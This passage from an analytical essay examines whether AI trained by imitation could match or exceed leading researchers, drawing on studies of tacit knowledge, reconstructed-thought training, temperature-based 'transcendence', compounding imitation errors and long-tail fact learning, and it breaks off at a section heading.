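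AI companies occasionally offer mathematicians about $5,000 for a single hard problem, mainly to test models, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Some eminent people have refused, including Mohammed Abouzaid, a prize-winning mathematician at Stanford, who turned down an invitation in 2025 because he wanted a public and independent effort instead. Others join the companies. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. If OpenAI records and trains on the work of employees like Tsimerman, it will have demonstrations that outsiders can't buy.

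AI companies buy much of their expert data for RL rather than imitation. Huxiu describes demand moving from labels toward tasks, practice environments and programs that check answers, all of which are used for RL. The detailed criteria from the Mercor project also suit RL. DeepSeek trains on scores that a model assigns using such criteria, and says that this requires only a small set of human annotations. The billions of dollars that AI companies have paid for expert data have therefore bought fewer new demonstrations than the total suggests. Some of those demonstrations may not come from humans, since Huxiu relays reports that sellers get experts to vouch for AI-generated data.

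### Does the scarcity matter?

A model might need very little exceptional work to learn from if it learns most of the necessary skills elsewhere. It can learn mathematics, programming and how to argue from ordinary text. It would then need the best papers only to identify the right way of using those skills. In principle, identifying one option among many takes little information. For example, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person from a million.

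The way developers train models gives this idea some support. The K2 Team writes that pretraining provides most of a model's knowledge and general language ability, and that later stages improve the model in selected areas. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and used only about 330 billion, or 2% as many, for final fine-tuning. But 330 billion tokens is over 100,000 times as many as one researcher's papers contain, so this success doesn't show that a few million would be enough. The team also writes that the model trails its competitors most in expert-level scientific reasoning.

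When FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI, came out in 2024, Terence Tao said that the relevant training data was "almost nonexistent", according to Sensi Tech Hub. Less than two years later, mathematicians were discussing whether AI would eclipse them. So models became very good at mathematics despite a shortage of expert examples. But their developers also trained them on reward, which can make up for missing demonstrations when a program can check the answers.

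Whether pure imitation works depends largely on whether the training data already contains examples of the skills. If a leading researcher does consistently what ordinary researchers do on their best days, a few million tokens of that researcher's work might be enough, depending on how well models learn from rare examples. But if the researcher's advantage comes from steps recorded only in private notebooks, giving the published papers more weight in training will not supply those steps.

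## Which research skills are missing from published work?

Some research skills are missing even from private notebooks, because the people who have them cannot describe them or do not notice that they are using them. In the 1950s the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and has to turn more sharply at lower speeds. Most cyclists do this without being able to state the rule, and someone who had only memorized the rule would still fall off.

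Imitation learning needs examples of a skill, not a description of it. Fluent speakers can rarely explain their grammar, but language models have learned it from their sentences. So a skill that people can't explain can still be easy to imitate. Skills are harder to imitate when they leave little trace in the training data.

### The tidy story in a scientific paper

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar called the scientific paper a fraud because its usual form misrepresents the thinking behind it, not because scientists make up their facts. Writers present their observations in the results section as if they had expected nothing, then pretend in the discussion to ask whether the observations mean anything. In Medawar's view, scientists start with a guess and use it to choose which experiments to run and which observations to treat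 as relevant.

In the example of the unstable training run, a paper might report that a corrupted file caused the problem. It would probably leave out why the researcher suspected the data when most of her colleagues would have lowered the learning rate again.

Medawar admitted that he was exaggerating, and machine learning papers now usually announce their main idea on the first page. But they rarely explain where it came from. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced eight projects whose authors had explained their steps. In one, the researchers wanted a model to describe tables after learning from only a few hundred examples. An early result showed that copying facts from a table was easy to learn from so few examples, but writing good sentences was not. They reread one of the papers they had started from and noticed that its method handled copying and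 writing separately, so they could replace the writing part with a pretrained language model. Someone who saw only the final design could easily miss that a disappointing result had led to it.

### Learning to build a laser

The best-known evidence that written accounts are not enough comes from *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974). In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. The next year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. He could easily tell who had learned to build the laser, because it either worked or didn't.

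None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Many needed several visits, because even the scientists with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One of them had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

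Instructions could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A British group found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both versions worked.

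Some scientists left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. So the study is stronger evidence about what papers contain than about what they could contain if their authors tried.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar pattern. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, a Moscow team had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but no Western laboratory had got beyond about 50 million. Collins observed and interviewed a group in Glasgow that was trying to reach higher values. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He returned in the summer of 1999,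 and after another week of work they measured a Q of over 100 million.

The Moscow team's book already contained some of what the Glasgow group needed. The crystal hangs from a thread, and the book said that a film of fat where they touch was important, but not how much to use. It also had a diagram with a very short thread, which readers could easily take for a rough sketch. By working beside the visitor, the group learned that short threads did save time and that a poorer vacuum was good enough for most trials. They also learned to grease the thread by running it behind an ear. Most of all, they learned patience from the visitor, who would keep making tiny changes for days, while they had been inclined to accept a value after a morning of matching results.

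An Australian group reported repeating the Moscow result independently in July 1999, so laboratories can sometimes rediscover such skills by trial and error. An imitator could do the same if it had a laboratory and had learned to respond to failure. Authors could also describe some of these skills. Collins suggests that papers state how hard a result was to get, for example that the first success took 17 months and 165 runs.

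### Missing methods and good mentors

A large project in cancer biology measured how often papers leave out necessary details. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), by Errington, Denis and colleagues, describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team could not design a complete protocol for any of them from the paper alone. About 9% of the experiments needed only a few clarifications, while 51% needed moderate to extreme clarification. Papers often left out catalog numbers, the number of cells injected into a mouse, or the time between an injection and a measurement. The original researchers were very helpful with 41% of the experiments, and were no help or did not reply for 32%. The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

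Most of these gaps are facts that the authors could have put in a table, unlike the skill in Polanyi's cycling example. The test was also strict, since an experienced laboratory can fill some gaps with its usual practice. But once laboratory work started, 67% of the protocols needed changes, even though reviewers had approved them and many of the original authors had helped. Better instructions would therefore probably have solved only part of the problem.

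Working with a great scientist may teach skills that their papers don't. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found in the 1970s that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked under older laureates. Those she interviewed said they had learned standards and ways of thinking more than facts. But the number could also be high because eminent scientists can choose the most promising students.

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi (2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists to try to separate the effects of teaching and selection. They grouped mentors who had similar reputations and publication records and attracted similar students. Within each group, they looked at people whose mentor won a prize after training them. Chemistry World reports that these people were two to four times as likely to have outstanding careers. According to Kellogg Insight, Uzzi attributes the difference to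 tacit knowledge, which he thinks mentors pass on best face to face. He adds, though, that students have to use it to break new ground.

The comparison can't rule out that ambitious students spot future prizewinners before prize committees do, or that such mentors also help with jobs and nominations. Still, the mentors' papers were available to everyone, so an advantage this large suggests that their students got something the papers didn't provide.

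A student may also gain by learning from more than one expert. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues followed 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that those who combined the ideas of their graduate and postdoctoral mentors did better (*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, 2018). This slightly supports training an imitator on several leading researchers.

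### Which fields need which skills?

Researchers could write down much of what is missing from papers, such as why they chose one problem over another, why they gave up on a method, and which quick checks they ran before trusting a result. Much of this seems too obvious or embarrassing to mention, but recordings of researchers narrating their work would capture a good deal of it.

Skills that depend on hands and instruments are harder to record. A member of the Glasgow group judged whether a crystal had enough grease on it by looking at the band the thread had left. He could say that it looked like slightly too little, but he could not describe what the right amount looked like. Video might help, but it would not show how a tool feels in the hand.

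Mathematics needs almost none of these physical skills. Its papers contain the finished proof but usually leave out the failed attempts, the small cases the author tried first, and the author's reason for believing the theorem before proving it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins argues that even algebra depends on unstated rules, such as that x means the same in chalk as in print. Language models have learned rules like these from examples.

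Machine learning research happens on computers, so the skills missing from its papers mostly involve judgment. An experienced researcher knows when to stop a training run, which examples to read, and when a surprisingly good result probably means test questions have leaked into the training data.

Laboratory science needs both manual and intellectual skill. An imitator without a body could plan experiments and interpret the results, but would depend on people or robots to carry them out. Alignment research consists mostly of machine learning, mathematics and argument, so a plan to copy alignment researchers avoids most of the difficulties of reproducing manual skill. It still faces the problem Medawar described, that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to their results.

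### Can a model infer the thoughts behind a text?

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply 7,907 by 7,919 to get 62,615,533. A model that reads the page from left to right sees 62,615,533 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist can copy a measurement from an instrument into a results section, but a model would have to know how the experiment turns out to predict that measurement. Human ability therefore doesn't limit how difficult the training task can be. To predict a great researcher's next sentence as well as possible, a model would need to represent the thinking that produced it.

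This is right about the task, but a model may never learn to do it well. A model that can't factor large numbers can spread its probability over many possible primes, which adds little to its total error if such lists are rare. A text may also contain too little information. Yudkowsky describes a person's text as the shadow of their thoughts, and Connor Blake, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how anyone knows that the shadow contains enough to recover them. The primes can be recovered because there is only one answer, but many different histories could lead to the same paper. A researcher who tried three methods and one who tried thirty might publish the same text, and no amount of intelligence could determine from the text alone which of them wrote it.

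An imitator can do just as well without recovering the thinking that actually led to a paper, as long as its own way of thinking leads to equally good ideas. The risk is that training produces a way of thinking that explains finished papers but doesn't work on new problems.

### Training on reconstructed thoughts

Developers can also try to supply the missing thoughts directly. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat each text as the product of thoughts that the author did not write down. Their method has four steps:

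1. A program cuts every document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. An existing language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads a chunk and the text before it. It then writes the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led the author to the chunk.
3. A smaller model learns to predict the chunks and thoughts together. In half of the examples the thoughts come first, which teaches the model to think before writing. In the other half the chunk comes first, which teaches it to infer thoughts from text.
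4. When someone asks the trained model a question, it writes out thoughts before its answer.

The test used a small model and 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. After training repeatedly on the plain text, the model solved 5.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. With thoughts added to the text by GPT-4o-mini, it solved 25.4%. Training on 8 billion tokens of different human text, about seventeen times as much, gave only 11.2%. But GPT-4o-mini was a much stronger model, and some of its mathematical ability probably reached the smaller one through the thoughts. Training on documents that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include more reasoning gave 19.4%.

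Ruan and colleagues then had the small model write the thoughts itself, after a start on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each chunk X, it wrote four possible thoughts Z. The program picked one at random, with chances proportional to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

The numerator is the probability that the model would write the thought and then the chunk. The denominator is the probability that it would write the thought after seeing the chunk. Dividing by the denominator corrects for thoughts that are too easy to produce once the model has seen the chunk.

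Suppose the chunk is the researcher's decision to open the faulty batch. The thought "the fault may be in the data" has a 2% chance of coming up beforehand and makes her decision 60% likely, so the numerator is 2% × 60% = 1.2%. The thought "something is still wrong" has a 20% chance of coming up but makes the decision only 1% likely, so its numerator is 20% × 1% = 0.2%. If the model writes both thoughts equally often in hindsight, the program is six times as likely to pick the first. The small model then trained on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process, improving for at least three rounds without any program checking answers to mathematical problems.

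Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, used a simpler method on a larger scale. They had a small model write the thoughts of an imagined expert reading each document, and added these thoughts to the end of the document. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of this material averaged 43.9 on five tests, compared with 26.2 for one trained on the same amount of ordinary text. On several tests, some of their models beat the small model that had written the thoughts, which they attribute to a text being easier to explain than to write. The thoughts about expert-level documents were shorter than those about undergraduate ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that expert texts need more specialized concepts but not more steps. Another possibility is that the small model had less to add when it didn't fully understand the text.

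All these tests have known answers, unlike research. *Structure Liberates* (Mooney, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real research. In that study, a large model wrote 120,000 accounts of how a researcher might get from a set of earlier papers to a new project. For half of them, the model knew which paper had actually resulted. Smaller models trained on that half wrote more varied research plans, which scored 2% higher than plans from models trained on the other half. The gain is small, and the scores are a language model's judgments of the plans, not results from carrying them out. Such judgments can be wrong. In 10 of 26 cases in a blind comparison by Li and Chen, a judge that read only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the idea that researchers had actually pursued.

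A model with access to the finished paper may also reproduce the tidy account that Medawar complained about. *IdeaTrail* (2026) reduces this risk by having one model propose each step without access to the paper, while a second model with access checks that no step reveals the result. This makes the path more realistic, but it can't recover the particular dead ends that the original researchers met.

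None of these experiments is pure imitation of people. Ruan and colleagues' first experiment and Wang and colleagues' method are distillation, because other models wrote the thoughts. Ruan and colleagues' small model is a borderline case, because it scores its own attempts when it weights its thoughts, but only by how well they account for human text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) also trains its model with rewards. The model first imitates text with added thoughts. It then learns by RL, with a judge scoring whether its thoughts led to a continuation like the original, and finally by RL on mathematical answers. It averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% for a model that had only the last stage.

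A stricter version could start from thoughts that people had spoken or written. Ruan and colleagues started their repeated process with about 550 million tokens of thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who narrates their work would produce about 4 million tokens a year, by the earlier estimate, so matching that amount would take about 140 researchers a year. At $100 per narrated hour, this would cost about $12 million. An AI company could easily afford that, but it would be much harder to find 140 outstanding researchers willing to do it.

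## Does imitation produce the average of its examples or something better?

Even 140 outstanding researchers would differ in ability and disagree about what to do next. A model trained on all of them has to combine their different choices into a single forecast. Its work may be about as good as the group's average or better than anyone's in the group, depending mostly on how developers sample from the forecast and whether the researchers tend to make the same mistakes.

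### Why the model matches the group

Suppose that 100 researchers face the unstable training run from the first section. Sixty of them open the faulty batch of data, which is the right move, and 40 lower the learning rate. If the model gives opening the batch a probability of q, its average error over the group is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The error is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.98 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.6, the share of researchers who made that choice. A model that had worked out the right answer and gave it a probability of 90% would have a larger error, so training would push it back toward 60%.

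The same holds for any number of people and options. If f₁ to fₖ are the probabilities with which k demonstrators give the answer y to a question x, the forecast with the smallest error is their average:

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k.

A good imitator reproduces the mix of people's choices without averaging them. If half of a group of drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, it picks one side or the other rather than averaging the two and hitting the tree.

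Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that ordinary sampling from such a mixture cannot beat the best demonstrator. The model's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' expected scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three researchers succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, the model succeeds 50% of the time. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern, so a bigger network would not help.

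But the proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) drops that assumption, because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If the specialist in each field writes 90% of the texts about it, a model that imitates their combined texts is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time in both fields. So the model beats both overall but is slightly worse than the cryptographer at cryptography. This probably explains much of why language models know more than any one person, but it does little for a plan that needs great depth in one field.

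### How a low temperature takes a vote

Developers can do better by lowering the temperature. At temperature T, the model raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so as T approaches zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer. Since each probability is the share of demonstrators who gave that answer, this amounts to holding a vote among them and choosing the most common answer.

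Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrators choose the right step, and the other 40 each make a different mistake. A model trained to imitate them is right 60% of the time with ordinary sampling, about 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and always at a temperature near zero. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, meaning that a model trained only to imitate performs better than every demonstrator in its data.

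Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the winner of the vote scores better on average than the best demonstrator. This can happen even with one demonstrator, if that person usually knows the answer but sometimes picks at random, because the vote removes the random picks. It can also happen with specialists who each know one field and guess in all the others. Suppose there are ten specialists and ten possible answers, and the nine specialists who don't know the answer spread their guesses evenly. The right answer then wins with 19% of the vote, 10% from the specialist who knows it and 9% from the others' guesses, while each wrong answer gets 9%.

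Abreu and colleagues tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made mistakes independently. A small language model trained on what these experts wrote got over 80% of the facts right at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 such models did about as well as a single expert.

### An experiment with chess players

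People's mistakes are not independent, and chess is a good test of how much that matters. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess. The training games came only from players rated up to 1000 for the first model, up to 1300 for the second and up to 1500 for the third. The models received the moves as text, without a picture of the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

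At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. That is 500 points above the best player in the first model's data, and a player with a 500-point advantage can expect to score about 95% against a weaker opponent. The third model did not play better than the best player in its data.

The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move, and these moves differ from player to player, so the vote removes many of them.

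Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data was less diverse. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 were less varied than those of players rated up to 1000. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. This is plausible, but they could only measure diversity in positions that occur in many games, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

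An earlier project found the same mixture of random and shared mistakes. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, trained nine versions of a chess imitator called Maia, each on 12 million games by players within a narrow band of ratings. Each version plays better than the players it learned from. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the weakest version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out one another's odd mistakes (*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*). But averaging cannot remove mistakes that most players at a given level would make. Even when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

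Choosing better demonstrators can also help. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained an imitator on games between players rated at least 1800. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised the imitator's rating from 1837 to 1890, though some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### When the best step is a minority view

Now suppose 100 researchers face a harder problem. Forty choose one conventional step, 30 choose another, 25 choose a third, and only five see the correct one.

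| Temperature | Most popular conventional step | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 12% |
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.8% |
| Near zero | 100% | Never |

A low temperature made the model perfect in the earlier case, but on this problem a temperature near zero would make it do worse than a researcher picked at random from the group. The model would almost always give the group's most common answer, which here is wrong. Recording more researchers would not help if they divided in the same way, since the wrong answer would only become more certain to win the vote.

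Researchers mostly differ in where they make algebra errors, write bugs or forget control experiments, so an imitator sampled at low temperature could be more reliable at such work than any of the people it learned from. They are more likely to share mistakes in choosing a problem or a hypothesis, because researchers in a field have teachers, textbooks and fashions in common. In the early 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and an imitator that gave their most common answer would have done the same. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren thought that bacteria caused most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing it.

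Raising the temperature is not much of a solution. It helps in the table because there are only four options. Real research has thousands of bad steps that almost nobody takes, and a high temperature makes all of them more likely too. Most minority views are wrong, and the frequencies don't show which ones are right. If somebody can choose among many samples, a temperature of 1 works better than 0.5, because sixteen samples would include the correct step about 56% of the time instead of only about 12%.

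Language models also apply the temperature to each token in turn rather than to whole ideas. Suppose 40 researchers write "Restart the run", 30 write "Lower the learning rate" and 30 write "Lower the batch size". Restarting is the most popular plan, but 60% of the sentences begin with "Lower", so a model at temperature zero starts with that word and produces a plan that only 30 researchers chose.

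To favor the five researchers who were right, the model needs information from outside the vote. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), some earlier methods for learning from noisy demonstrations assume that experts supplied most of the data. Its own method needs no quality labels for training, but an expert must answer at least one question to settle which of the possible interpretations is right. Labels that separate strong demonstrators from weak ones could also settle this, if the model has learned what the strong ones know. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can learn this. It studied a later version of Maia that takes a player's rating as an input, in positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. With the rating set below 1200, retraining only the last layer raised the model's rate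 of best moves from 14% to 83%. So a model that plays like a weak player may still contain much of what it needs to play well.

Sometimes no demonstrator knows the correct step, but several know parts of it. Abreu and colleagues simulated this by giving the two facts needed to answer a question to different experts. For example, one expert might know which company a person works for, and another where that company has its headquarters. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly when it had to reply at once, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly. An imitator can go beyond everyone in its data this way, and some scientific advances combine known facts from different fields. But the model had seen 80,000 examples of the same kind of combination, and finding which facts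 are worth combining is usually the harder part of research. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Copying the failures

In the cases so far, the model could do whatever its demonstrators did. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes what might happen when it can't. A person stacks some blocks. In 95% of trials they succeed in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. A robot learning from this person needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

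People would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the human demonstrator never does that, so a slow success never matches the demonstrations, while a robot that always fails matches them 5% of the time. By many natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time.

One of the measures Christiano mentions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. It has two directions, and he doesn't say which he means. If P is the person's behavior and R is the robot's, one direction is

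D(R‖P) = Σ R ln(R/P),

where the sum runs over fast success, slow success and failure. A robot that always fails has R = 1 for failure, where P = 0.05, so its divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3. A robot that succeeds slowly has R = 1 where P = 0, so its divergence is infinite. Failing wins easily.

Training a model to predict people minimizes the other direction, D(P‖R) = Σ P ln(P/R). In this direction, both robots have infinite divergence, because the person often succeeds fast and neither robot ever does. Christiano's result therefore depends on the direction, at least when the robot can never succeed fast.

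Suppose instead that each robot has a 0.1% chance of a fast success. In the direction that prediction uses, the divergence is about 6.4 for a robot that fails the rest of the time. It is about 6.7 for a robot that succeeds slowly the rest of the time, except for a 0.1% chance of failure. The failing robot still has a slightly lower divergence because slow success never appears in the data. But learning the missing skill makes a larger difference. Raising the chance of a fast success from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the divergence by 0.66, which is more than the gap between the two robots. In the other direction, the same improvement lowers the divergence by only 0.01.

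Cohen's reply to Christiano fits this calculation. He argued that a good predictor minimizes the divergence from the human to the imitator, and so will learn everything the human can do that it is able to learn. He accepted that the predictor could fail in the way Christiano describes if it had too few examples or approximated ideal prediction badly. He thought the wish for the robot to just complete the task was really a wish for a safe AGI, which would be better than an imitator.

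Cohen is right about an ideal predictor, but we have too few examples from leading researchers. Suppose an expert sees in one step that a proof will work, and a model could only reach the same conclusion through fifty steps that no expert writes down. The model can easily copy the expert's confident tone and occasional wrong leaps, but not the insight. The fifty steps are the model's equivalent of stacking the blocks slowly. Adding reconstructed thoughts to the training data, as Ruan and colleagues did, is one way to make such steps learnable.

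Christiano's own suggestion is to have the system maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behavior, but that is no longer pure imitation. A more recent paper, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a learner might get part of the benefit from demonstrations alone. It shows that choosing the model that makes the demonstrations most probable can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose the answer to every question in some set is 0, but a learner also considers the possibility that both 0 and 1 are acceptable. Every demonstration fits both views, so the learner may answer 1 to a new question. The paper describes a different learner, which considers possible standards of correctness and doesn't try to match how often the demonstrator gives each answer. If the demonstrations are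 correct, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible standards. The result covers single answers, and it's unclear how anyone would list the possible standards for good research.

### Do small errors build up?

A research project has many steps, and an imitator that makes a small mistake may reach a situation that its demonstrators never faced. Imitation learning for self-driving cars had this problem. Careful drivers rarely drift toward the edge of the road, so the cars had few examples of how to recover, and a car that drifted slightly would then drift further.

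In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the damage from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. If an imitator has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it wastes about 2 steps on average in a 20-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. The task is five times as long, but the waste is 19 times as large. If the imitator recovered after each bad step, it would waste only about 1 step in 100. Complete logs show such recoveries, so they would help more than papers.

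Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised this theory. They studied imitators that minimize the usual logarithmic error, as language models do, and use the same parameters at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expert's score − imitator's score ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n.

Here R is the highest possible score for the whole task, N is the number of behaviors the model could have learned, and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula does not include the length of the task because enough demonstrations limit the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at any point, however long the task is. If every step earns its own score, R grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

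The formula is more useful for showing how errors grow than for estimating how much data is needed. For a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, the formula requires nearly two trillion demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 10% of R, but real networks learn from far fewer. If the expert's choices are partly random, as a researcher's probably are, the error can shrink much more slowly as demonstrations accumulate. If every step has its own score, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

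The most doubtful condition is that the model must be able to represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using neural networks as the experts and giving each imitator the same design as its expert. Imitators that learned to control a walking stick figure or play an Atari game did no worse on longer tasks. In a third task, which required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complex expert, and the imitator's errors increased.

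Nobody can give an imitator the same design as a human researcher, so it may not be able to represent the researcher exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model can't represent its demonstrator exactly, errors can grow with length again. The measured gap between the model and the demonstrator can exceed the best achievable gap by a factor proportional to the number of steps. This applies to every training method that adds up errors one step at a time. Other methods avoid the problem in theory, but the one that avoids it completely takes too much computation to be practical. The 2024 result therefore shows that errors need not build up quadratically, but it gives little assurance about models that imitate people.

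Experiments with language models show both the problem and a partial solution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but among those that had to answer without thinking first, even the best made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of the trials. When they put false totals into the record of earlier steps, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less affected.

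We would expect this from a predictor of mixed human text, because a log full of errors was probably written by someone careless, who is likely to make more. Models that reason at length before they answer did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one reply. But these models learn from RL as well as imitation.

Demonstrators can also correct an imitator without scoring it. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the imitator acts, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The answers become new demonstrations, some of which show how to recover from the imitator's mistakes. For a research imitator, leading scientists would have to read its logs and write the next entry themselves, which would take a lot of their time.

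## How well do language models learn what they rarely see?

The papers of 200 leading researchers make up less than 0.002% of a large training set. A model trained by imitation can learn what is special about them only if it learns well from rare examples. Most studies of this have tested how well models learn facts, which are easier to count and grade than skills. Early language models learned rare facts badly. Current models do much better, but they are still worse at rare facts than common ones.

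### The first measurements

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For "Where was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when ten documents mentioned both subject and answer, and over 55% when ten thousand did.

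To check that the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions with many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the model had already done poorly on them. Extending the trend in accuracy with model size, they estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times as many as it had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

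Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were just as pessimistic in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Of their 14,000 questions, 4,000 were about the least popular subjects. On these, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got only 19%.

### What current models know

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They gave models the opening of a Wikipedia page, cut off just before a name or date, and checked whether the models could supply it. Then they asked about the same fact in ordinary questions, without the page.

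Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most viewed fifth. But without reasoning first, it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised these figures to about 83% and 96%.

Even an obscure Wikipedia page is fairly prominent in training data, so tests of more obscure facts show larger gaps. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven grades of obscurity. GPT-5.5 scored 67% in the second hardest grade, but the best models scored only 22% to 28% in the hardest, partly by guessing. Models are also less accurate on rare subjects when they write at length. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects, but 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones.

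In some questions, Li asked models to identify computer scientists and name something connected with their work. On average, models recognized 59% of the scientists with at least 10,000 citations and 7% of those with fewer than 100. But models recognized scientists with a Wikipedia page or a very popular software tool at least 86% of the time, whatever their citation count. Models seem to learn about researchers largely from what other people write about them.

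Fame also helps models learn some facts more than others. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years, which appear in fewer texts.

### Why rare patterns come late

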